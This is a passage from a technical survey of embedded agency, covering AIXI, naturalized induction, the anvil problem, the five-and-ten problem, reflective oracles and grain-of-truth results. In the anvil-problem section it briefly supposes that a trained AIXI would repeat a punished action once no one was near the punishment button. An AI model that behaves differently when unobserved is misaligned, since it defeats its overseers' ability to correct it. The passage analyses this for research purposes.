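The criticism of separation is mainly conceptual. Its proponents accept that Solomonoff induction solves the problem Solomonoff posed, but deny that a person or a robot faces that problem, because both are part of the world they study and their thinking is a process in that world. Bensinger's wiki entry *Naturalized Induction* describes the real problem as the unsolved task of designing a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things its hypotheses describe.

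### Three open questions

Solomonoff's problem includes a rule for scoring predictors. At each step, a predictor scores $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the bit that came next. Its overall score is the sum of its scores on all Turing machines that print bits, with shorter machines weighted more heavily, as in Solomonoff's prior. Soares asks what would replace each part of this rule for a learner inside its environment, and finds three open questions.

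The first question is which environments to include. Almost no Turing machine contains a given algorithm, and it would be strange to grade a learner on environments in which it could not exist. One could include only machines that embed the algorithm, but no one has a satisfactory definition of embedding. The same program can run on a chip, run in encrypted memory, or be carried out on paper by a million clerks. A definition broad enough to cover all of these may also cover accidental matches, since with an elaborate enough code one can read almost any computation into the molecules of a bucket of water. The set must also contain the real universe. Soares notes that the Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but scientists once thought the world was Newtonian. A learner meant to surpass its programmers' knowledge shouldn't have today's physics built in.

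Soares then asks what counts as learning well. The logarithmic score works for Solomonoff's predictor because the predictor cannot affect the bits it predicts. An embedded learner could put a lid over its camera and predict darkness almost perfectly from then on. It could also build a better camera and learn more, but its percepts would be harder to predict. Soares asks whether a learner should get credit for making its world more predictable, or for building new sensors. The environment can also change the learner's internals, so by the end of the test it may be unclear which part of the world to grade.

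The remaining question is how to weight the environments. Solomonoff's weights depend on program length, so if possible realities are not programs, simplicity needs a new definition. Soares hopes that an answer would also show how the fact that a reasoner exists should affect its beliefs.

A defender of the classical theory could stipulate the environments and the weights, much as Solomonoff fixed a universal machine. Scoring is harder to stipulate because it requires a way to describe how a learner's own computation affects what happens to it.

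### The Heating Up game

Soares illustrates this difficulty with a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X opens the box and takes all ten, but working out how to do it requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The box also has a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and neither action gets the agent anything.

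Suppose that X consists of sending a code to the box, and compare three agents:

| Agent | How it chooses | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Takes a prize without further thought | P | 1 |
| Ben | Searches for the code and overheats | X | 0 |
| Carla | Already has the code in memory | X | 10 |

In Hutter's framework, an environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and returns percepts. Ben and Carla send the same action, so any such program must give them the same reward. The game gives one of them 0 and the other 10, so no environment in Hutter's sense represents it. Adding a temperature reading to the percepts would not help, because the program still could not read the private tape on which Ben did his search. Making the program random would not help either, because both agents would have the same chance of each reward.

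One can patch the framework for a single agent. An environment in which X yields a reward of 0 gives Ben the reward he would actually get. But it gives the wrong reward for Carla, and for Ben if he had found a way to calculate the code that generated less heat. Soares wants a measure of performance that covers such comparisons. To apply one, he would have to locate the agent in its environment and work out what it could have done, which depends on its hardware.

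A better reply is to treat thinking as an action. If Ben has to send "run one more step of the search" through his output channel, the environment can calculate the heat from the number of requests. But the controller that decides whether to send the next request gives off heat too. If the controller is tiny, so is the heat that the model leaves out. The game thus refutes exact separation, but an approximate separation might still be good enough. Some defenders of AIXI consider such cases far-fetched, but Hutter's robot with a nearly flat battery is in much the same position as Ben if thinking drains the battery.

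### Agents computed by their environment

Three years before Soares's report, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposed a framework that can express this game. Orseau and Ring build it in two stages. In the first, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's memory and code, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At each time step, the agent proposes its own next version, and the environment determines the actual one. Even here, no agent can do as well as every other in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all other agents 1.

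In the second step, the environment runs the code as well. The agent is now a set of bits inside the environment, and the best agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, at most $\tilde l$ bits long. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of each later state of the agent given its earlier ones. The function $u$ assigns a value to the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The formula has no separate actions and percepts, and it needs no limit on computing time because the environment determines how much the agent can compute.

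Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and $u$ is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may have to learn about its surroundings to avoid the gliders. The Heating Up game can be described in the same way. If $\rho$ includes the physics of heat, the initial programs for Anna, Ben and Carla lead to payoffs of 1, 0 and 10.

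But the agent does not do the maximising in this formula. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice. They suggest that $\rho$ should contain whatever the programmers know about the world. Soares objects that $\rho$ already describes our beliefs about the environment, so the definition explains little about how a reasoner inside the world should form its own. The designer is in effect a Cartesian agent with a single action, the choice of $\pi_1$. Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are part of the environment too, but the formula treats $\pi_1$ as if nothing in the world determined it.

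Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grant that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. In the Game of Life example, if gliders come from only one direction, the best initial square might be a heart behind a row of "eaters" (patterns that absorb gliders), and this square would not learn anything.

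### An inductor that excludes itself

Solomonoff's inductor can handle any computable environment because it is larger than all of them. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a general feature of dualistic agents. Soares argues that limiting the inductor to a realistic size does not solve the problem. Suppose it considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per percept. (Hutter's AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI, has similar limits.) Running all of the roughly $2^l$ such programs can take about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. The world that contains the inductor must perform all these steps, so it exceeds the limit of $t$ steps per percept. The inductor therefore gives probability zero to its own existence. For $l = 1{,}000$, the world would exceed the limit by a factor of up to about $10^{301}$. Raising $t$ would not help, because the inductor's running time would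 grow in proportion.

This argument shows that realizability fails, but it establishes less about the inductor's predictions. Suppose the inductor's camera faces a lamp that is on at one step and off at the next. The program that prints 1010… predicts every percept, although it describes a world with no lamp and no inductor. For a deterministic sequence, the proof of Solomonoff's error bound requires only that some program in the hypothesis space print the right percepts, whether or not the program otherwise resembles the world.

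The bound no longer guarantees good predictions when percepts depend on very long calculations, such as the inductor's own. If the inductor's camera faces its own screen, the next percept may be the result of a calculation that no hypothesis can carry out in the time allowed. A short program may still predict the screen if the output has a simple pattern, and a probabilistic hypothesis may still give reasonable odds.

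Defenders of the classical picture reply that a computable agent can learn a model of itself without simulating itself step by step. In Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, this reply comes from Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, who argues with Rob, a character speaking for Bensinger and Yudkowsky. Xia points out that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one, and that a small program can contain generalisations about larger programs. Storage need not be an obstacle either, since a program can print its own source code. An inductor with a limit of $t$ steps could include a hypothesis that describes the inductor as a warm box that usually predicts the lamp correctly. The reply gets some support from the many people who have believed in an immaterial soul and still learned that a blow to the head affects thinking.

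Rob answers that an agent needs both a good self-model among its hypotheses and a reason to rely on that model before doing something drastic to its hardware. He argues that for every program that correctly treats the agent as a physical object, there will be simpler ones that fit the same past percepts but predict something else when the hardware changes.

### The anvil problem

The standard example of such a failure is the *anvil problem*, a name that Bensinger credits to Yudkowsky. If AIXI had a robot body and were rewarded for scientific discoveries, it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Bensinger argues that AIXI can learn a great deal about the computer without recognising that its own thinking depends on it. It might expect to go on seeing the laboratory after the impact, or even to see better without a lens in the way.

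Xia first suggests that the programmers could train AIXI by punishing it slightly whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Rob replies that this would teach it which dangers its programmers notice, and that they might miss exotic ones. AIXI might also suspect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, which would outweigh a small punishment at the top. And if it saw that punishments came only when someone's hand was near the button, it would have good reason to try again when no one was there.

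Xia then proposes deleting every hypothesis that predicts further rewards after death. Rob objects that no one can list in advance every sequence of pixels that a camera might show just before it is destroyed. Xia next suggests starting AIXI in a simulation of hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Rob replies that this false belief would either lead to other delusions or be dropped once AIXI tested it. Xia then suggests adding a third symbol to 0 and 1 that means death and that nothing else can ever follow, or letting hypotheses be programs that halt. Rob accepts that both are easy to define, but objects that a program that reproduces all past percepts and then halts is longer than one that reproduces them and continues. By the time AIXI reaches the cliff, it will have seen many punishments, all of which ended. Rob compares it to someone whom a toaster has strangely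 burned and cut all morning, who has good reason to expect another injury but almost none to think that the universe will end if they try to make toast again.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that AIXI already has a way to represent death. Because some programs stop printing, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues leave them unnormalised and interpret the shortfall as the probability that no percept will come:

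$$L_\nu = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid \text{history, action}).$$

If an environment $\nu$ gives probability 0.5 to one percept, 0.4 to another and zero to all others, the agent has a 10% chance of receiving no percept, and so of dying, at that step. An agent that receives no percept takes no further action, because its policy specifies actions only in response to percepts.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this shortfall exactly like a chance of death, meaning a state in which every later reward is zero. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if all rewards are positive. If all rewards are negative, it takes any action that is sure to kill it, because zero is the best reward available. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it can make the agent suicidal.

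AIXI can learn how dangerous its environment is only while it survives. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses. Under the first, each step carries a 10% risk of death. The second predicts the same percepts in the same proportions, but with no risk of death. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. Its estimate of the risk per step therefore falls from 5% at the start to about 2.6% after ten steps and about 0.05% after fifty, even if the true risk is 10% throughout. Martin and colleagues prove that the estimate tends to zero along the sequence of actions AIXI actually takes, provided the true environment is computable.

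AIXI can still consider other actions deadly. If jumping off a cliff would kill it and it never jumps, the hypotheses that jumping is fatal and that jumping is safe predict the same percepts, so their relative probability never changes. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal in the sense that no action could kill it.

This corrects the claim that AIXI cannot represent its own death at all, but it does not answer Rob's argument about simplicity. The theorems do not show that AIXI will give much probability to death by anvil. A small probability may be enough, however, because AIXI drops the anvil only if that maximises its expected reward. Suppose it expects 100 units of reward if it carries on as usual, and assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the anvil ending everything. That risk lowers the expected reward from dropping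 the anvil by 0.1 units, so AIXI will drop it only if it expects to gain more than 0.1 units by doing so.

### Exploration and damage to the hardware

Some defenders regard the anvil as a problem of *safe exploration*, or learning when some mistakes are irreversible. Reinforcement learning theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can always recover from its actions. Without that assumption, any learner needs prior knowledge or supervision. Even an agent that fully understood that it was a physical object could destroy itself if it had never learned what anvils do.

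Rob accepts that new experiences are hard for any learner. But he can see other people die or suffer brain damage and apply what he learns to himself, because he thinks he is like them. He says AIXI cannot draw the same inference from an identical machine, because neither machine's hypothesis space includes all of AIXI.

This overstates the difference for percepts. A program that models AIXI's surroundings can include the camera and its cable, and predict what AIXI will receive if the cable is cut. Engineers can disconnect the camera briefly so that AIXI can test the prediction. If AIXI comes to expect that a falling anvil would leave it with blank observations and zero reward forever, it has as much reason to avoid the anvil as if it expected to die.

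Damage to AIXI's thinking is harder to represent. AIXI reads its past actions from a record. If a magnet on one of its circuits makes it choose "left" where its formula required "right", the record says "left", and AIXI treats this as its own choice.

Defenders have proposed a modified AIXI that ignores the record of its past actions and recalculates from its percepts what it should have done at each step. If it can also watch its own arm, it will notice that the arm's movements sometimes differ from what the formula prescribes when engineers interfere with the circuits. The simplest explanations of this would involve the physics of the circuits and imply that an anvil could permanently end the agent's control of the arm. The modified agent still cannot represent the circuits as the source of its choices, and it depends on engineers to run the harmless experiments first. Any practical version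 would also be an approximation, which might mistake its own past errors for interference.

Few of the arguments on either side are theorems. Wyeth (2025) reports in a post that he looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and found none. He and Hutter then proved positive and negative results about *joint AIXI*, a variant that predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

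### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger's preferred solution is to change what a hypothesis is. In AIXI, every hypothesis is a program, and a fixed rule treats the program's output as what AIXI perceives. *The Problem with AIXI* calls this rule a "bridge axiom" because no evidence can revise it. Bensinger would replace it with *bridge hypotheses*, which an agent can doubt and test. Such an agent has beliefs about its own sensations and computations, beliefs about a physical world, and bridge hypotheses about which physical states those sensations and computations are. For instance, the agent could ask whether its sensation of a "4" is the same thing as a certain string of bits in a computer's memory.

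A toy model shows how this might help with the anvil. The prior weight of a world $w$ combined with a bridge $b$ is $2^{-(\ell(w)+\ell(b))}$, which favors simple worlds and simple bridges. Suppose $w$ contains two computers, one with a camera facing a red wall and the other with a camera facing a blue wall. One bridge identifies the agent's percepts with the state of the first computer's memory, and an equally short bridge identifies them with the state of the second's. When the agent sees red, it eliminates the second bridge without changing its beliefs about the world.

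Now suppose an anvil is about to fall on the first computer. Once the memory is destroyed, the remaining bridge has nothing to refer to, so the agent expects its percepts to end, even if it has never seen anything like that happen. To expect to survive, it would need a longer bridge, such as "the first computer's memory, and after that the second's". According to Rob, AIXI instead needs the extra bits to predict its own death.

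However, a long enough bridge can extract any percepts from any world. An agent could believe in an almost empty universe and encode its whole history of percepts in the bridge. The toy model's prior discourages this by weighting a bit of bridge the same as a bit of world, but nothing in the model justifies the equal weighting. Bensinger lists how to choose a prior for bridge hypotheses and a formalism for hypotheses in general as open problems.

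Dividing beliefs into three kinds may be a mistake. The division assumes that the agent has a definite record of its own sensations, which it then connects to a model of the world. This nearly brings back the assumption of delivered evidence. An embedded agent accesses its own sensations through a physical process, so a magnet near the wrong circuit could change the record of what it sensed.

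## When the agent must predict itself

An agent that models itself as part of the world has beliefs about its own actions, because its actions are events in that world. AIXI has no such beliefs. It predicts the consequences of an action it won't take by running its hypotheses with that action as input. An agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions needs another way to predict their consequences, and the obvious one is to condition on the action.

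### Conditioning on an action that will not happen

Suppose Emmy can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and wants as much money as possible. To evaluate taking the \$5 by conditioning on that action, she has to divide by the probability that she takes it. If she knows she will take the \$10, the result is 0/0. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code and its situation also knows its action, so it has this problem with every choice. Demski and Garrabrant add that giving up logical omniscience doesn't solve the problem, since a more limited reasoner may still work out what it is about to do.

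An undefined value for the \$5 bill does no harm if Emmy takes the \$10 anyway. But she might instead be certain that she will take the \$5. The value of the \$10 is then undefined, so she can't compare the two, and she can't detect the mistake from her probabilities.

One could try to avoid the division by replacing conditional probabilities with logical implications, but the *five-and-ten problem* shows how this goes wrong. The approach is appealing because Emmy may be able to prove "if I take the \$10, I get \$10" from a description of the world, whatever she ends up doing.

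### The five-and-ten problem

The problem involves two programs, an agent $A$ and a universe $U$, each of which can refer to the other's source code. The universe outputs whatever the agent outputs, so taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

"If $A$ outputs 5, then $U$ outputs $x$; and if $A$ outputs 10, then $U$ outputs $y$",

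where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. This looks like a sensible design, since the agent takes the smaller bill only when it has a proof that the smaller bill is better. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the \$5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable" in some formal system strong enough to do arithmetic. *Löb's theorem* is

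$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove $\Box P \to P$, meaning that a proof of $P$ would imply the truth of $P$, then it can prove $P$. Even a trustworthy system therefore cannot prove $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$, because if it could prove this for "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

Let $P$ be the sentence "If $A$ outputs 5, then $U$ outputs 5; and if $A$ outputs 10, then $U$ outputs 0." The argument has five steps.

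1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent's search will find this proof, or another with $x > y$, and the agent will output 5.
2. The universe then outputs 5 as well, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not output 10. In classical logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false is true, so the second half of $P$ is also true.
4. A proof of $P$ would therefore imply the truth of $P$. Steps 1 to 3 use only the source code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out itself and prove $\Box P \to P$.
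5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the \$5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, although everything the agent has proved is true. The agent can also prove from the universe's source code that if it outputs 10, the universe outputs 10. Together with $P$, this correctly implies that the agent will not output 10. The agent's mistake was to treat a logical "if" as information about what would happen.

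The example may seem rigged, because the agent outputs 5 when it finds a proof and 10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that looks through proofs in order of length, stops at the first one that gives a payoff for each action, and takes the action with the higher payoff. In this simple universe it takes the \$10, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If a more complicated program with the same behaviour replaces $U$, the agent may find a spurious proof first.

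### Uncertainty and exploration

Real agents are never quite certain what they will do, if only because hardware can fail. A little uncertainty removes the division by zero, but the conditional probabilities may still be useless. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

With invented numbers, suppose the left path gives a reward of 5, and the right path gives 10 to a healthy agent and 0 to a damaged one. The agent assigns probability 0.001 to going right. Nine-tenths of that probability is for going right because of damage, and one-tenth is for going right while healthy. Conditional on going right, its expected reward is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which is less than 5. So it goes left, as it expected to, and never learns that the right path is better.

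*Epsilon-exploration* makes the agent take each action at random with a small probability. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will learn the reward for taking the right path. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices.

Even an agent that explores by acting at random learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. A random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it or regards it as a freak event. A candidate who concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile, and made it a policy, would not get the job.

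People have no trouble taking the \$10. Someone who is sure they will take the \$10 may have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the \$5", but those ideas only confirm a good choice. A formal agent can have equally absurd ideas about taking the \$10 and therefore take the \$5. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something they do not yet understand.

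### A grain of truth

Self-prediction also arises when other agents try to predict the agent. Anna and Ben play *matching pennies*, in which each shows one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose Anna's program simulates Ben's and copies its choice, while Ben's simulates Anna's and does the opposite. To choose, Anna's program has to run Ben's, which has to run Anna's, and so on forever, so neither program ever shows a side.

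Bayesian players could instead learn each other's strategies from experience. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this works in an infinitely repeated game if every player plays a best response to their own beliefs, and those beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. They called the second condition a *grain of truth*, and it is realizability applied to players in a game. Under these conditions, play eventually comes close to an *$\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

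The condition is much harder to meet than realizability usually is. If Ben is a Bayesian too, his strategy is a best response to his beliefs about Anna, and Anna's hypothesis space has to contain that strategy. Ben's hypothesis space has to contain Anna's strategy in the same way. This requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class like this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some step $t$ (possibly infinite), or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects to face one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat,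 which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside it. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that for many games, including matching pennies, no class of strategies can satisfy four natural conditions at once. The first is that the players learn to predict each other. The second is that simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class. The third is that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomised one plays with more than some fixed probability. The fourth is that each player always has a nearly best response within the class. Researchers took this and similar results as a sign that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem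 might rarely apply.

### Oracles that answer at random

The solution was to let programs query an oracle about each other instead of running each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines this oracle as an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, a query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$. The oracle must answer "yes" if $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$, and "no" if $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$. Otherwise it can give either answer, and it can choose at random.

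The oracle avoids contradiction because it can randomise. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is above 1/2, the program probably outputs 0, so the oracle should always have answered "no". If $q$ is below 1/2, the program probably outputs 1, so the oracle should always have answered "yes". Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to randomise.

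Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists, but their proof did not show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a procedure that approximates one. At stage $k$ it searches tables of rough answers to the first $k$ queries, with probabilities in multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs each program in those queries for $k$ steps to check whether a table contradicts itself. If a table passes, the procedure extends it to the next query with finer probabilities, and if no extension passes, it backtracks. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. This oracle is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can approximate it as closely as one likes but can't compute how close the approximation is.

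Leike and colleagues use this oracle to find a large class with a grain of truth. Their hypothesis space contains every environment that a randomised program could compute with the oracle's help. It also contains a Bayesian mixture of all these environments. Because the oracle can make an agent's choices, the space also contains any environment with an agent that acts optimally under that mixture. Suppose action $\alpha$ has an expected value of 0.7 and action $\beta$ has 0.5, with values between 0 and 1. The agent specifies a program that outputs 1 with probability $(0.7 - 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6$ and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. The oracle has to answer "yes", so the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values were equal, the oracle could answer at random, and either action would be optimal. Anna and Ben can therefore each include the other in their hypothesis space, even though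 neither agent is weaker than the other.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply, because the class violates his condition on deterministic strategies. Using the oracle, a strategy can do the opposite of the first program on a list at step 1, the opposite of the second at step 2, and so on. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so at some step each one takes an action that this strategy would never take there.

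A grain of truth still doesn't guarantee good play. Leike and colleagues imagine two Bayesians playing matching pennies without knowing what game it is. Anna keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while Ben always plays heads, so Anna wins two rounds in three. Ben could win every round by doing the opposite of Anna, and Anna could win every round by always playing heads. But each began with a strong belief that any departure from their routine would lead to zero reward forever, so they never test this belief and find out that it is false.

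*Thompson sampling* solves this problem by adding randomness. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues show that agents who do this converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know the game at first.

The 2016 proof left a gap, which two of its three authors later helped to close. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the earlier paper claimed to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions without constructing the class of strategies or proving the claim. They construct a single strategy that serves as a model of an unknown opponent. For every strategy in the class, this model gives each sequence of actions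 at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. Bayesian players who model each other this way converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game without Thompson sampling.

This theorem requires all players to share one oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify that. They suggest the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. It matters because many reflective oracles exist, and they may give different answers where the definition does not determine the answer.

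These agents also avoid the five-and-ten problem, but only because Leike and colleagues still treat actions as inputs, as in AIXI. An agent's hypotheses can include perfect copies of it, but they don't assign probabilities to its own actions.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to give AIXI beliefs about its own actions is to treat them as more data. Wyeth and Hutter do this with *joint AIXI*, which applies Solomonoff's prior $\xi$ to the whole history of actions and percepts. Its probability for the next percept $e_t$, if it takes action $a_t$, is

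$$\frac{\xi(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t)}{\xi(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1} a_t)}.$$

The prior gives every finite sequence some positive probability, so the denominator is never zero.

In AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts well, whereas in joint AIXI it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions. Suppose two hypotheses have predicted every percept equally well, but the first gave the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1. Joint AIXI multiplies the odds in favor of the first by nine, while AIXI leaves them unchanged. Joint AIXI also counts the action it is considering as evidence, which is how the agent in the cosmic-ray example went wrong.

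Researchers had generally assumed that this design would fail, because joint AIXI violates realizability. All its hypotheses are easier to compute than its own choices, so none of them describes the process that produces its actions. Wyeth and Hutter tested whether this stops the agent from learning about its percepts. They used a very simple environment in which the percept copies the action, so the agent gets a reward of 1 if it outputs 1 and a reward of 0 if it outputs 0.

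For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns this. The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, on a certain sequence, joint AIXI's probability for the correct copy keeps dropping below some fixed number less than 1. Each drop lowers the total probability it gives to the percepts so far. If the fixed number were 0.9, for example, fifty drops would bring the total below 0.6%, and it would keep falling towards zero. For ordinary AIXI, this total can't fall below the prior probability of the copying environment.

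Normalising the prior, so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 always add up to one, removes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised version learns to predict every deterministic environment under any sequence of actions, provided the interaction never ends.

Together, the two results imply that the original joint AIXI does not come to expect the wrong percept in the copying environment, because normalising would not help if it did. Most of the probability it withholds from the correct copy goes to the possibility that no percept will come, which Martin and colleagues treat as death. On that reading, joint AIXI makes no lasting mistake about what its actions do, but it repeatedly suspects that it is about to die.

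Wyeth and Hutter chose the sequence of actions to be as bad as possible for the predictor, and no computer program could generate it. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and may never produce a sequence like that. If it settled on always outputting 1, the history would be an endless string of 1s, which a short program can print, and joint AIXI's predictions would converge to the truth. Nobody has proved either that joint AIXI fails or that it succeeds on the actions it would take. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with an element of chance.

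### Separate models of self and world

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent with two mixtures, one over environments and one over policies that it might itself be following. To evaluate an action, Self-AIXI predicts what would happen if it took that action now and then behaved as it expects itself to behave. AIXI instead searches through all its possible future actions and assumes that it will take the best ones. Someone deciding whether to join a gym reasons like AIXI if they work out an ideal training schedule and assume they will follow it, and like Self-AIXI if they predict how often they will actually go.

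Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. The proof assumes that the policies Self-AIXI considers include its own, but Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies for which this is true. This is a one-player version of the grain of truth problem, and a reflective oracle solves it. The proof also requires Self-AIXI to be "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition that nobody had shown to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

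Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove that condition. They mainly study another agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment. AIQI predicts the total reward that would follow each action, given that it will go on acting as it does. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it takes a random one. They prove that with suitable settings its expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and they use the same technique to prove a similar result for Self-AIXI.

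Random exploration is important here. Kim and Lee cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet this standard if $\varepsilon$ is less than a quarter of the range of possible rewards. Their result for AIQI also requires a grain of truth, because AIQI has to predict an agent that uses those same predictions. They too suggest a reflective oracle.

Self-AIXI's two mixtures are independent, so it learns nothing about the world by learning about its own habits. This matters when the world contains a copy of the agent. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as independent of its copy's should defect, since it gets more by defecting whatever the copy does.

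*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that do not treat the two as independent. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that contains both the agent and its surroundings, and the agent predicts its actions and percepts from the same mixture, as joint AIXI does. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to its copy making the same choice, it expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ from defecting, so cooperation is better if $q$ is greater than 5/7.

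Solomonoff's prior favours universes in which agents resemble each other, because these universes have shorter descriptions. Describing two unrelated agents of 100 bits each takes about 200 bits, but describing two identical ones takes only a little over 100, enough to describe one agent and add "twice". Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

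They use a reflective oracle to give their agents a grain of truth, which joint AIXI lacks. They prove that such agents converge to what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that no one takes. Leike and colleagues note that their own agents, too, cannot learn about parts of an environment they never interact with.

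Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself. *Causal* decision theorists hold that Anna should consider only what her choice causes, and it does not cause her copy's choice. *Evidential* decision theorists think she should choose the action she would be happiest to learn she had taken. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents in an embedded setting should reason evidentially. The prisoner's dilemma supports their view if one accepts that cooperating is right. But the agent that avoided the better path because of cosmic rays was also reasoning evidentially, and a grain of truth does not guarantee that it would ever try that path.

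### What the theories keep

| Agent | What it predicts | Is the truth in its hypothesis space? | Is its own action evidence about the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | Not if the world contains AIXI | No |
| Reflective agents (Leike and colleagues) | Percepts, including those that depend on equally powerful agents | Yes, with a shared oracle | No |
| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | No | Yes |
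| Self-AIXI | Actions and percepts separately | Assumed in 2023; yes with an oracle | No |
| Embedded agents (Meulemans and colleagues) | Actions and percepts together | Yes, with an oracle | Yes |

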